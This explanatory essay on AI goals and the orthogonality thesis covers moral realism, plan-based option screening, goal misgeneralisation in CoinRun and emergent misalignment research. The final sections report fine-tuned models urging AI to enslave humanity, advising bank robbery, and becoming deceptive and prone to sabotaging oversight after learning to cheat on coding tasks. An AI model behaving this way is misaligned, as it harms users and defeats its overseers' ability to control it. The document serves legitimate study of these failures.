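In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Dennis agrees with Totschnig that AI systems may change their goals, but for a different reason. The claim that a rational agent will never do anything that changes its goal assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions perfectly. No agent can, because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. So an agent that avoids every action it expects to change its goal might still change it by accident.

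Dennis adds that real systems may not strictly maximise anything. A system with limited time may take the first action that is good enough. It may also prefer a safe action with a modest result to a risky one with a higher expected result. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state to reach, such as having enough paperclips, rather than a quantity to increase for ever. Dennis thinks that systems that decide in these more complicated ways might sometimes change their goals deliberately.

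This makes goal preservation a less reliable prediction, but it does little to support Müller and Cannon, who expect an intelligent system to revise a bad goal because it has seen what is wrong with it. A system that changes its goal by mistake has not judged the old goal, and the new one could be worse.

Totschnig says that an agent is fully autonomous only if it can decide its own final goal. Dennis disagrees. She describes a system whose highest goal is to serve humanity. It makes paperclips while people need them, then switches to making something else when there are enough. Its highest goal never changes, yet many people would call it fully autonomous, and Dennis thinks it is unclear that they would be wrong.

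Her example also shows that whether a machine appears to question its goal depends on the level at which that goal is fixed. The machine judged paperclips by their usefulness to people, so someone who saw only the factory would say that it had questioned its goal of making paperclips and given it up. It would have no such standard for judging whether to serve people at all.

### When moral knowledge would change conduct

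The goal-preservation argument would fail if a sufficiently intelligent system had to discover what is right and then had to act on it. Häggström identifies three assumptions that would make this true:

- Realism: some moral claims are objectively true.
- Knowability: any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones are true.
- Motivating force: an agent that knows what is right is thereby moved to do it.

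He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Each assumption is necessary because without realism there are no objective moral truths to discover, without knowability the system might never discover them, and without motivating force it might discover them and carry on as before.

Kant thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more motivated to follow it, while Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Bostrom says that Hume's theory of motivation can support the thesis, but that the thesis does not need it.

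Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent of them would hold both (0.65 × 0.41 ≈ 0.27). Dung thinks that realists are more likely to reject internalism, which would make the true figure lower. The survey did not cover whether moral facts can be known, though Dung says that few philosophers now defend moral scepticism.

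Even these assumptions may not be enough. On weaker versions of internalism, moral judgements motivate only agents who meet some further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet it. On the strong version, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. But Dung argues that even this is not comforting, because strong internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Strong internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say only that the professor is not making real moral judgements. In the same way, if a superintelligence called killing wrong and then killed everyone, they could say that it had not really judged killing to be wrong.

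Müller and Cannon also consider the opposite assumption, that no goal is better than any other. Reflection could then find no better goal, and the orthogonality thesis would stand. But they think anyone who holds this view can call human extinction a risk only by their own standards, and can't even discuss whether those standards are better than anyone else's. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical about moral realism and still discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost daily. People who share some values can argue about what follows from them without supposing that every intelligent being must share them.

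In practice, learning to reason well may involve learning to care about morality. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that sensitivity to the moral features of a situation may develop together with sensitivity to its other features. If so, designers might find it hard to remove one without damaging the other. This could be true even if the orthogonality thesis is true, because it concerns how minds develop.

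Dung replies that the ability to recognise moral features is still different from the goal of responding to them. To undermine the thesis, he says, someone would have to show that a system needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks current methods give some reason to doubt this, because engineers can train systems to maximise almost any reward they specify. He leaves open whether every such reward would also produce the very broad abilities of a superintelligence.

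### Whether revised goals would be better ones

If a system did revise its final goal, the new goal need not be kinder to people. A machine with a harmless goal might reflect and conclude that the world would be better without humans because they are cruel to other animals. Checking its original goal carefully would not protect anyone against this.

Moral truth might not protect people either. Häggström recalls a case Bostrom discusses in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are nowhere near that efficient, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion or so galaxies become hedonium. Müller and Cannon also think there are some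 arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

Häggström treats this as a matter of probability. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that his three assumptions hold and that true morality protects humanity, and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent. The possibility that a superintelligence would discover morality reduces the danger, but it would have to be almost certain to make the danger negligible.

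He also describes possibilities between the extremes, based on a suggestion from Armstrong. A system's final goal may change as the system reflects, until it reaches a stable goal, one that further reflection leaves unchanged. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could be stable. If the three assumptions about morality hold, there may be only one stable goal. There could also be a few, some good for people and some terrible, or none, in which case the system's goal would keep changing forever. If there were a few, designers could not give a system a lasting goal of their own choosing. They would have to find out which starting goals lead to the good stable ones, and build the system with one of those.

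## Whether reasoning well requires ruling options out

Deutsch, like Müller and Cannon, treats openness to other tasks as a strength, but considering an option takes time. While a system weighs its choices, some may disappear, new ones may arise, and the rest may gain or lose value. AIXI can compare every course of action only because it is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power. Any real system has to leave most options out, so leaving them out could be part of reasoning well.

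### Plans that screen out options

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people rule out options largely through the plans they have already made. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied this idea to artificial agents. It sketched a design for an agent with limited time and computing power, whose existing plans limit how much more reasoning it does.

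On Bratman's account, a plan affects later reasoning in two ways. Suppose a woman decides to visit her sister on Friday and take the morning train. The decision gives her new problems to solve, such as how to get to the station. It also screens out options that conflict with it. When her dentist offers a choice of appointments, she passes over Friday morning without weighing it against the visit. She weighed the visit against other things when she made the plan, and she doesn't do so again each time a conflicting option comes up.

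Someone who has settled on a plan would still reconsider it if her sister rang to say she had flu. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a screen that allows for such cases by letting through an option that conflicts with the current plan if it looks important enough at first sight to trigger an override. The first look has to be quick, because fully assessing every option would use up the time the screen is meant to save, so the screen will reject some good options and let through some poor ones. Ideally an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know that without reconsidering.

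In the model of considered options, a plan removes actions incompatible with it from C, the set of actions the agent compares. The agent is then missing those options, but as a result of its own earlier choice, and only until the plan ends or something triggers the override.

### Bold and cautious agents

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) examines how firmly an agent should stick to its plans. The experiments used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by moving tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear as the agent works, at a rate the researcher sets. A "bold" agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsiders at every opportunity.

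Which policy is better depends on how fast the grid changes and how long planning takes. Suppose a trip to a hole takes ten moves, and that if the hole disappears during the trip, it does so after the fifth move. The bold agent carries on and wastes the other five moves. The cautious agent reconsiders after every move, so it notices at once, but each reconsideration takes time. This is how much time each would lose over 100 trips, measured in moves:

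| Trips on which the hole disappears | Time to reconsider once | Lost by the bold agent | Lost by the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 95 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 250 | 75 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 950 |
| 50 | 1 | 250 | 750 |

The cautious agent does better only when holes often disappear and reconsidering is quick. A third agent could beat both by reconsidering only when its own hole disappears. If it could notice the disappearance without effort, it would lose at most 50 moves in any of the four cases. The calculation leaves out better holes that appear during a trip, and including them would favour the cautious agent.

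Pollack's experiments replicated and extended Kinny and Georgeff's finding that screening can be useful. In her more complicated grid, the agent also had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for a tile whose shape matched the hole. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered a plan before finishing it, while the least committed always stopped to weigh any change it noticed.

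More committed agents tended to score higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The gap between the most and least committed agents was modest. It grew and then shrank as the grid changed faster, but the least committed agent never scored higher than the most committed. At the slowest and fastest rates of change, the gap was not statistically significant.

Pollack attributes the peak to two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options arrive and the agent usually has time to think about them, so screening saves little. In a faster world, the agent has more to consider and less time to do it, so screening saves more. But in a fast world the agent also cannot complete most of its tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more.

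These results come from an artificial grid, but they make it hard to argue that a more intelligent agent always considers more options. However, none of the agents reconsidered their final goal of earning points. They only screened out instrumental goals for a while, so the experiments did not test whether permanently fixing a final goal helps or hurts.

The results also don't explain why a chess engine should be unable to leave chess. Deutsch says that chess programs improved by narrowing their attention, but an engine would need almost no time to consider once, between games, whether to play another. Deliberation takes time, which is a good reason not to keep considering that question during a game, but it doesn't justify making the engine unable to consider it.

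### What people treat as possible

People also screen out options that don't conflict with any particular plan. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. Earlier experiments suggest that this default also excludes many immoral acts.

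Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, reported three studies of how people judge possibility quickly and on reflection. Phillips describes the method in TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various responses were possible. Some responses were ordinary (taking a taxi), and others were physically impossible (levitating), immoral (hijacking a car) or irrational (selling the car in exchange for a lift). Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer each question, and the rest had as long as they liked. Both groups judged the same 144 possibilities.

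Participants who had to answer quickly called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while those who had time to reflect rarely did. The time limit made no real difference to answers about ordinary actions. In *The moral landscape of war*, Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect for immoral acts and found that it varied with how immoral the act was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child. They also expected a wartime setting to change what people treated as possible, since soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. The setting did not have the predicted effect.

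Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people use "impossible" as a practical shortcut, because there is usually no point in spending time on immoral or irrational acts. The shortcut would be dangerous if people applied it to everyone else, since someone who never imagined that a stranger might steal would not lock the door. In Neuroscience News' *The Impossibility of Immorality*, Phillips suggests that people have a second system for thinking about bad behaviour in others, and use the shortcut for their own actions and those of people close to them.

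These experiments don't directly show which options come to mind, because the participants had just read a description of each act and the question drew their attention to it. Some may also have used "impossible" loosely, as people do when they say "I can't miss her wedding". But Phillips and Cushman also found that the quick judgments had more influence than the reflective ones on whether people thought someone had been forced to act. This suggests that loose use of the word doesn't fully explain the effect.

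If people do leave such acts out of their own choices in the same way, they still understand the acts but don't consider them as options. Time to think seems to be enough to correct this, since participants who could reflect usually recognised the act as possible. Even participants who had to answer quickly judged immoral and irrational acts possible more than 60 per cent of the time, so they ruled them out only a minority of the time.

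### Acts that people find unthinkable

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that being rational requires some acts to remain out of the question, however long a person thinks. He begins with David Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agrees that the preference contains no logical mistake, but says we would think anyone who had it was crazy, because they would be prepared to make a choice that we could not bring ourselves to make under any circumstances.

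Frankfurt would worry about someone who carefully weighed destroying the world against protecting a finger, even if they decided to spare the world, because they had to think about it. "Rationality does not permit us to be open-minded and judicious about everything," he writes. When he calls such a choice unthinkable, he means that people cannot treat it as one of their options. They can still think about it, as anyone who reads Hume's example does.

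If the person never considers the act, the act is a missing option. But Frankfurt also describes people who judge that an action is appropriate, or even that they must do it, and then find that they can't go through with it. Those people considered the act, so they are closer to having no motive, with an aversion so strong that no reason could overcome it.

Frankfurt's argument is about rationality, which he distinguishes from intelligence. An insect that dodges a hand behaves intelligently because it keeps adjusting its movements to the situation, but it doesn't deliberate. Hume's madman might be as good as anyone at drawing valid conclusions. So Frankfurt gives no reason to think that ruling out terrible acts would improve a system's instrumental intelligence, and the madman fits the orthogonality thesis quite well.

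Frankfurt poses a more serious challenge to Deutsch's claim that no idea can be off limits to a general intelligence. He agrees with Deutsch about a good deal, and thinks that the ability to step back from one's desires and accept or reject them makes practical reasoning possible. But he argues that this questioning needs a starting point. Someone who suspended all their convictions in order to decide neutrally what to care about would have no standard to use. Deutsch might reply that people can question each standard with the help of the others. Frankfurt could answer that, even so, they cannot stop caring about something merely by deciding to.

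However, being unable to do something can also be a bad sign. A co-pilot who cannot bring himself to contradict his captain may feel much like someone who cannot bring himself to hurt a child, but the co-pilot's inability could kill everyone on board. In *Moral incapacity* (published online in 2010), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses people who could not have done something because it would never have entered their heads. He says that such an incapacity can be part of a person's character, and that it may be a virtue or a failing, such as "a kind of feebleness".

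Roman Altshuler explains Williams's view further in a chapter of *The Moral Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, edited by Perry and Herrera (2013). Williams distinguishes moral from psychological incapacity. Someone with a psychological incapacity would fail if they tried to do the act, while someone with a moral incapacity won't try. People also reason about the two differently. A man who knows he is too squeamish to eat a certain dish takes that as a fact about himself and orders something else. A man who considers defrauding a friend and concludes "I can't do that" has both made a decision and discovered something about himself.

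When the man first considers the fraud and rejects it, he has no motive to go ahead. If he later leaves fraud out of his plans because he already knows he couldn't do it, the option is missing as a result of his earlier decision. This resembles Bratman's account, except that the woman visiting her sister can cancel her trip whenever she likes. Williams says nobody can drop a moral incapacity at will, and that if they could, it would not be an incapacity.

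Williams's account has difficulty with people who cannot do what their deliberation supports. Altshuler describes a revolutionary who decides, after thinking it over, to shoot a traitor and then cannot pull the trigger. Williams replies that the incapacity need not come from actual deliberation, as long as the man could have concluded that he could not shoot by deliberating on the basis of his character. But it may be hard to tell whether the revolutionary's character stopped him or he panicked.

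Many people admire those who cannot act against their convictions. *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* discusses the words attributed to Martin Luther, "Here I stand. I can do no other." It observes that people do not see Luther's inability as a deficit, and that it even seems to give his decision more weight. But firmness is not enough to make a commitment good. Altshuler points out that someone might be committed to making others suffer for pleasure, and that such a commitment would hardly count against a moral theory that forbade it.

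An incapacity can therefore be part of someone's character and still be a defect. The co-pilot's deference may be as deeply rooted as Luther's convictions, but it stops him from doing something he has good reason to do. To judge an incapacity, we have to look at what it rules out and in which situations.

### Planners that change their goals

Research on goal reasoning provides evidence for the opposite view. An ordinary planning program looks for a way to reach the goal it is given. If something goes wrong, it may look for another way, but the goal stays the same. A goal-reasoning program can also respond to surprises by adopting a new goal.

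In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) presented a program of this kind called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). It combines a planner with components that explain unexpected events, generate goals and manage them. The researchers found that ARTUE performed well in a complex simulation and that each component contributed.

In a later experiment, described in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (2013), Klenk, Molineaux and Aha compared goal reasoning with two simpler approaches. They used a strategy game called Battle of Survival and a Navy training simulation. In both, the program could see only part of what was happening. One of the simpler approaches made a plan at the start and followed it, and the other made a new plan when necessary but kept the initial goal. Goal reasoning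 did better than either.

The second comparison is more informative because a program that replans is already flexible about means. Suppose the program's goal is to bring a harvester, a vehicle that gathers resources, back to base, and there are signs that an enemy is hiding nearby. A program that only replans might send the harvester home by another route, while a goal-reasoning program could first adopt the goal of setting up defences. The replanning program lacks that option because its goal is fixed, even though it may be able to represent defences.

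The scenarios probably suited goal reasoning, because the most successful behaviour in them involved responding to things hidden from the program. In a fully visible and predictable setting, time spent looking for new goals might be wasted, just as constant reconsideration is wasteful when Tileworld changes slowly.

Setting up defences also serves the original purpose, because it protects the harvester. A designer has to give a goal-reasoning program a way to choose new goals, and that method can work like a fixed final goal. Researchers have since built a program for a Navy ship that protects cargo vessels. The program works out what adversaries might do and how it could thwart them. It began to patrol without being programmed to, and it could in effect switch goals after an unexpected event without explicitly reasoning about several goals. These experiments show the value of changing instrumental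 goals, but they don't show that a program does better if it can reject its final goal.

### Screens that can be lifted

The argument that thinking takes time and effort supports ruling options out provisionally, so that they can be reconsidered when circumstances change. The woman who passes over Friday's appointment avoids a pointless comparison, but she would think again if her sister fell ill. Klenk and colleagues' fixed-goal planner can respond to a surprise only by looking for another way to reach the same goal. Ruling options out permanently saves only slightly more time than allowing a quick override, and it will fail whenever the best action is among those excluded.

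Another reason to want a permanent screen may be that other people can rely on it. A charity would prefer a treasurer who never considers stealing to one who reconsiders it whenever the bank balance grows. If very high stakes can lift a screen, a dishonest person can exploit it by making the stakes seem high. But a reliable screen can also cause harm. Williams's account allows for a butler whose honesty compels him to tell a constable that his master is at home. If the constable were corrupt and had come to kill the master, the butler's honesty would help the constable do it.

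Moral incapacities may be less absolute than this example suggests. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) considers cases in which two of them conflict, as they might if the butler could neither lie nor betray his master. It proposes that each incapacity holds only if other things are equal, and argues that this does not remove its necessity. Incapacities may also change over time. Frankfurt says that people cannot start or stop loving something by deciding to, but can sometimes take steps that make a love more or less likely to last. A limit that depends on what someone loves could therefore withstand a bribe or a clever argument and still weaken after years of living differently.

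## What a system trained on one task learns to do and to pursue

An AI system's limits come largely from its training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve its performance on some measure, called the training objective. A system with a single training objective may still learn to do many things. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next piece of text, but they can translate, summarise, write programs and explain chess openings. Other systems are narrower, such as the version of AlphaZero that was trained to win at chess and can play no other game.

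### Three designs

A policy is a rule for choosing an action from what a system has observed. AlphaZero's chess policy has no input for the goal, because training built the goal into it. To make AlphaZero lose on purpose, its designers could keep the same inputs and outputs but would have to reverse the rewards and train it again. To make it play poker, they would have to replace the inputs and outputs as well.

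A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an extra input. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to go to the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher. Another goal in the paper is to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and return to the charger. One policy can serve both goals, so a user could switch the robot between them without retraining it. But the robot can act on a new goal only if it can represent that goal and its training has prepared it for goals of that kind.

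A language model receives the user's instruction as part of the text it continues, with no separate input for goals, so anyone who can write down a task can give it to the model. This flexibility comes partly from training the model to predict the next word. To do that in a cookery book, a court judgment or a French lesson, the model has to learn something about cooking, law or French. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) observed in *Reward is enough* that this one objective had brought progress on many problems that researchers used to study separately, such as grammar, summarisation and dialogue. Developers then train the model further to answer requests instead of just continuing them, for example by rewarding answers that people or another model rate as helpful.

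| Design | Where the goal is | What has to change for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for one game | Built in by training | The reward, followed by retraining, and often the inputs and outputs too |
| Goal-conditioned policy | In a separate input | The goal, if the policy can represent it and has learned to act on goals of that kind |
| Language model that follows instructions | In the text | The instruction, plus tools if the task involves more than producing text, and more training if the model lacks the skill |

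### One reward in a rich environment

Silver and colleagues also suggest that an agent could become generally intelligent by pursuing a single reward. Their argument is roughly this:

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to gain a lot of reward, almost whatever the reward is for.
2. An agent that gains a lot of reward must therefore have those abilities.
3. A powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error will acquire the abilities that its environment repeatedly demands.
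4. A single reward could therefore be enough to produce general intelligence.

They mean that the abilities would arise as by-products of pursuing something else, not just that a designer could give each ability its own reward, such as one for every grammatical sentence. One of their examples is an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. It would have to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Similarly, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels about the hiding places.

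On this account, AlphaZero is narrow because a board game requires little except skill at the game, not because it has only one goal. The pebble collector would also have a fixed final goal, but it would adopt many instrumental goals. If such an agent is possible, general competence does not require the ability to choose one's final goals. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards could produce similar abilities. They use the word "orthogonal" for this, as Bostrom does in his thesis, but their claim is about how intelligence develops.

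TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the hypothesis as too vague to mean much, and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is fair to the second step, which amounts to little more than the claim that a successful agent has whatever success requires. That claim leaves open whether a real agent would succeed. A pebble collector might learn to pick up the stones within reach and never discover that it could hire people.

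The third step is meant to fill this gap, but it is a conjecture. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their examples of existing systems are programs that play board and Atari games, and robots that learned to grip objects. They acknowledge that these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

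They also doubted that learning from recorded data would be enough. Records of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, would probably not show how to build a nut harvester. Language model developers have since combined the two approaches by first training a model on human text and then rewarding its answers. The success of these models therefore doesn't show that a single reward would have been enough without the text.

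Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent that has observed only one reward has no basis for adapting if that reward changes significantly. Their objection matters more for new tasks. They recommend giving agents several separate rewards, which an agent can combine differently when its goals change.

Suppose a delivery robot can deliver 10 parcels by a hill route, using 6 units of energy, or 7 parcels by a valley route, using 2. Its reward is the number of parcels minus half the energy. The hill route scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the valley route 7 − 1 = 6, so the robot takes the hill route. If electricity becomes more expensive and the reward changes to parcels minus all the energy, the scores become 4 and 5. A robot that recorded parcels and energy separately could switch to the valley route immediately, but one that recorded only the old totals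 would have to try both routes again.

Vamplew and colleagues add that a single number cannot express every goal. If a company wants safety to take priority over any number of parcels, no fixed penalty for accidents will work, because enough extra parcels would outweigh it.

But an agent's ability to adapt depends on its knowledge as well as its rewards. A robot that had received only the combined total could still switch routes quickly if it had learned how much energy each route uses. Silver and colleagues note that some agents learn to predict what they will observe and use those predictions to plan. So it matters whether an agent can become good at pursuing goals without learning how its environment works.

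### What an agent competent at many goals must have learned

Richens and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it cannot. Their theorem makes assumptions about three things:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It has at least two actions to choose from and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another depends only on that state and action, and never changes.
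- The goals consist of reaching certain states or taking certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. They can be combined into sequences ("do this, then that") and alternatives ("do this or that"). The longest sequences have n subgoals, where n is greater than 1.
- The agent has a goal-conditioned policy that makes no random choices. For every goal with up to n subgoals, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

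The theorem says that the agent's policy then contains an approximate world model. In other words, someone who knew only the policy could estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. If the estimate is P̂, its error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives some values of this limit:

| Subgoals in the longest sequence (n) | Failure rate (δ) | True probability (P) | Largest possible error |
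|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 5,001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.014 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it is reasonably competent at very long sequences. The theorem's guarantee is weaker for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is twice the true probability, so the agent might have learned nothing about that event.

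The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals and uses its choices to infer what it has learned. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door ten times, and the door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. If the robot can aim for either at most two openings or more than two, it should aim for more than two, which has a 62 per cent chance. If the dividing line is three, it should aim for at most three, which has a 65 per cent chance. An observer can infer from this switch that the door's probability of opening is between just over a quarter and just over a third. More pushes would narrow this range. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of goals like these.

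The result does not hold for short-sighted agents, which pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. A robot choosing the door more likely to open needs to know which door that is, but not how likely either is to open. It would make the same choice whether the doors opened 90 and 10 per cent of the time or 51 and 49 per cent. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent need not have learned the probabilities.

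They also tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so did not meet the theorem's condition on failure rates. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average, and the model improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly observable environments, randomness and less general agents.

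We can learn little from the theorem about single-task systems, because nobody can give a system with one built-in goal a series of either-or goals. Such a system may or may not have a world model. We know that AlphaZero has one from its design, not from the theorem, because its search simulates the results of chess moves. The theorem also does not directly support Silver and colleagues' claim about the pebble collector, because the collector has one reward and no input for other goals.

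The theorem also does not show that an agent with a world model knows about anything outside the environment in which it is competent. A robot that can carry out many errands in an office must have learned how the office's doors and lifts behave. But if the description of the robot's environment leaves out its off switch, the theorem does not imply that the robot knows about the switch.

An accurate world model makes it easier to give an agent new tasks, because a planner could in principle use the model to pursue any well-defined goal in the same environment. But Richens and colleagues stress that they have proved only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent might need a separate planner to use what it has learned for an unfamiliar purpose.

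### When the learned goal differs from the assigned one

A trained system can also keep its skills in a new situation but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

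The agent earned a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The levels varied widely in other ways, so the agent learned to get through ones it had never seen. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

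In the training levels, an agent would have earned the same reward whether it wanted the coin or wanted to reach the right-hand end, so the reward could not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues think the agent learned to move right because that was easier to learn. Further tests supported the explanation that it was moving right rather than heading for the wall at the end of the level.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test, even though ignoring the coin in training would have lowered its average reward only slightly. For example, if an agent always ran to the end and hit half of the randomly placed coins by accident, it would earn an average of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9 per level, compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin.

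*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result. It also reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Varying the coin's position works well if designers suspect that the agent is learning to move right, but they may not think of every goal that fits the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a method that relies less on their foresight. Its agent kept training in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there, and learned the intended goal.

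Langosco and colleagues found similar problems in other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in the training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so it is debatable whether the agent made a mistake.

In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys, an instrumental goal, had become something like a final goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants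 they have.

The CoinRun agent passes Armstrong's informal test for having a goal because it reaches the end of many different levels, though it may seem odd to attribute a goal to an agent that has learned to run to the right. Langosco and colleagues propose testing this more formally, by checking whether pursuit of some reward explains an agent's behaviour better than a mechanical rule does.

These agents could act only within their games, but their designers still couldn't be sure what goals the agents would pursue there. Restricting a system to a task limits the goals it can act on, but doesn't determine which of those goals it will learn.

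### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Language models are a harder case because they have many abilities before being given a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning (further training an already trained model) OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. They used 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws the user hadn't asked for.

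The paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

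They also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither produced the same effect. Because the educational version contained similar code, this suggests that the model learned something from the apparent intention behind the code, and not just from the security flaws.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions with correct and incorrect answers. Models fine-tuned on the incorrect answers gave malicious or illegal advice on other subjects, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly,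 one model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars told them to rob a bank.

A model might do this because it has copied a malicious style from its examples. To test whether examples were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, using reinforcement learning that gave higher scores to its own incorrect answers. They again found broad misalignment. A score contains much less information than a written example, so they suggest that training may have drawn on an idea of bad behaviour the model already had.

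Narrow training did not always have such broad effects. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned by Wang and colleagues' measure. When training on insecure code did make a model misaligned, fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misaligned answers.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a neural network's activity into features. One feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

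Later experiments support this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened individual features in four open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

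*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that suppressing a small group of related patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding the same patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

These results suggest how misalignment spreads, but they don't explain why fine-tuning strengthens a general tendency when the model could learn only to write bad code. One explanation, from research summarised in *Follow the Gradient*, is that the general tendency is a more stable solution and fits the training data better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative solution by varying how one model learned from a narrow dataset. They found no strong cases in which the model fitted the data as well and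 behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with the explanation, but another training method might still produce such a model.

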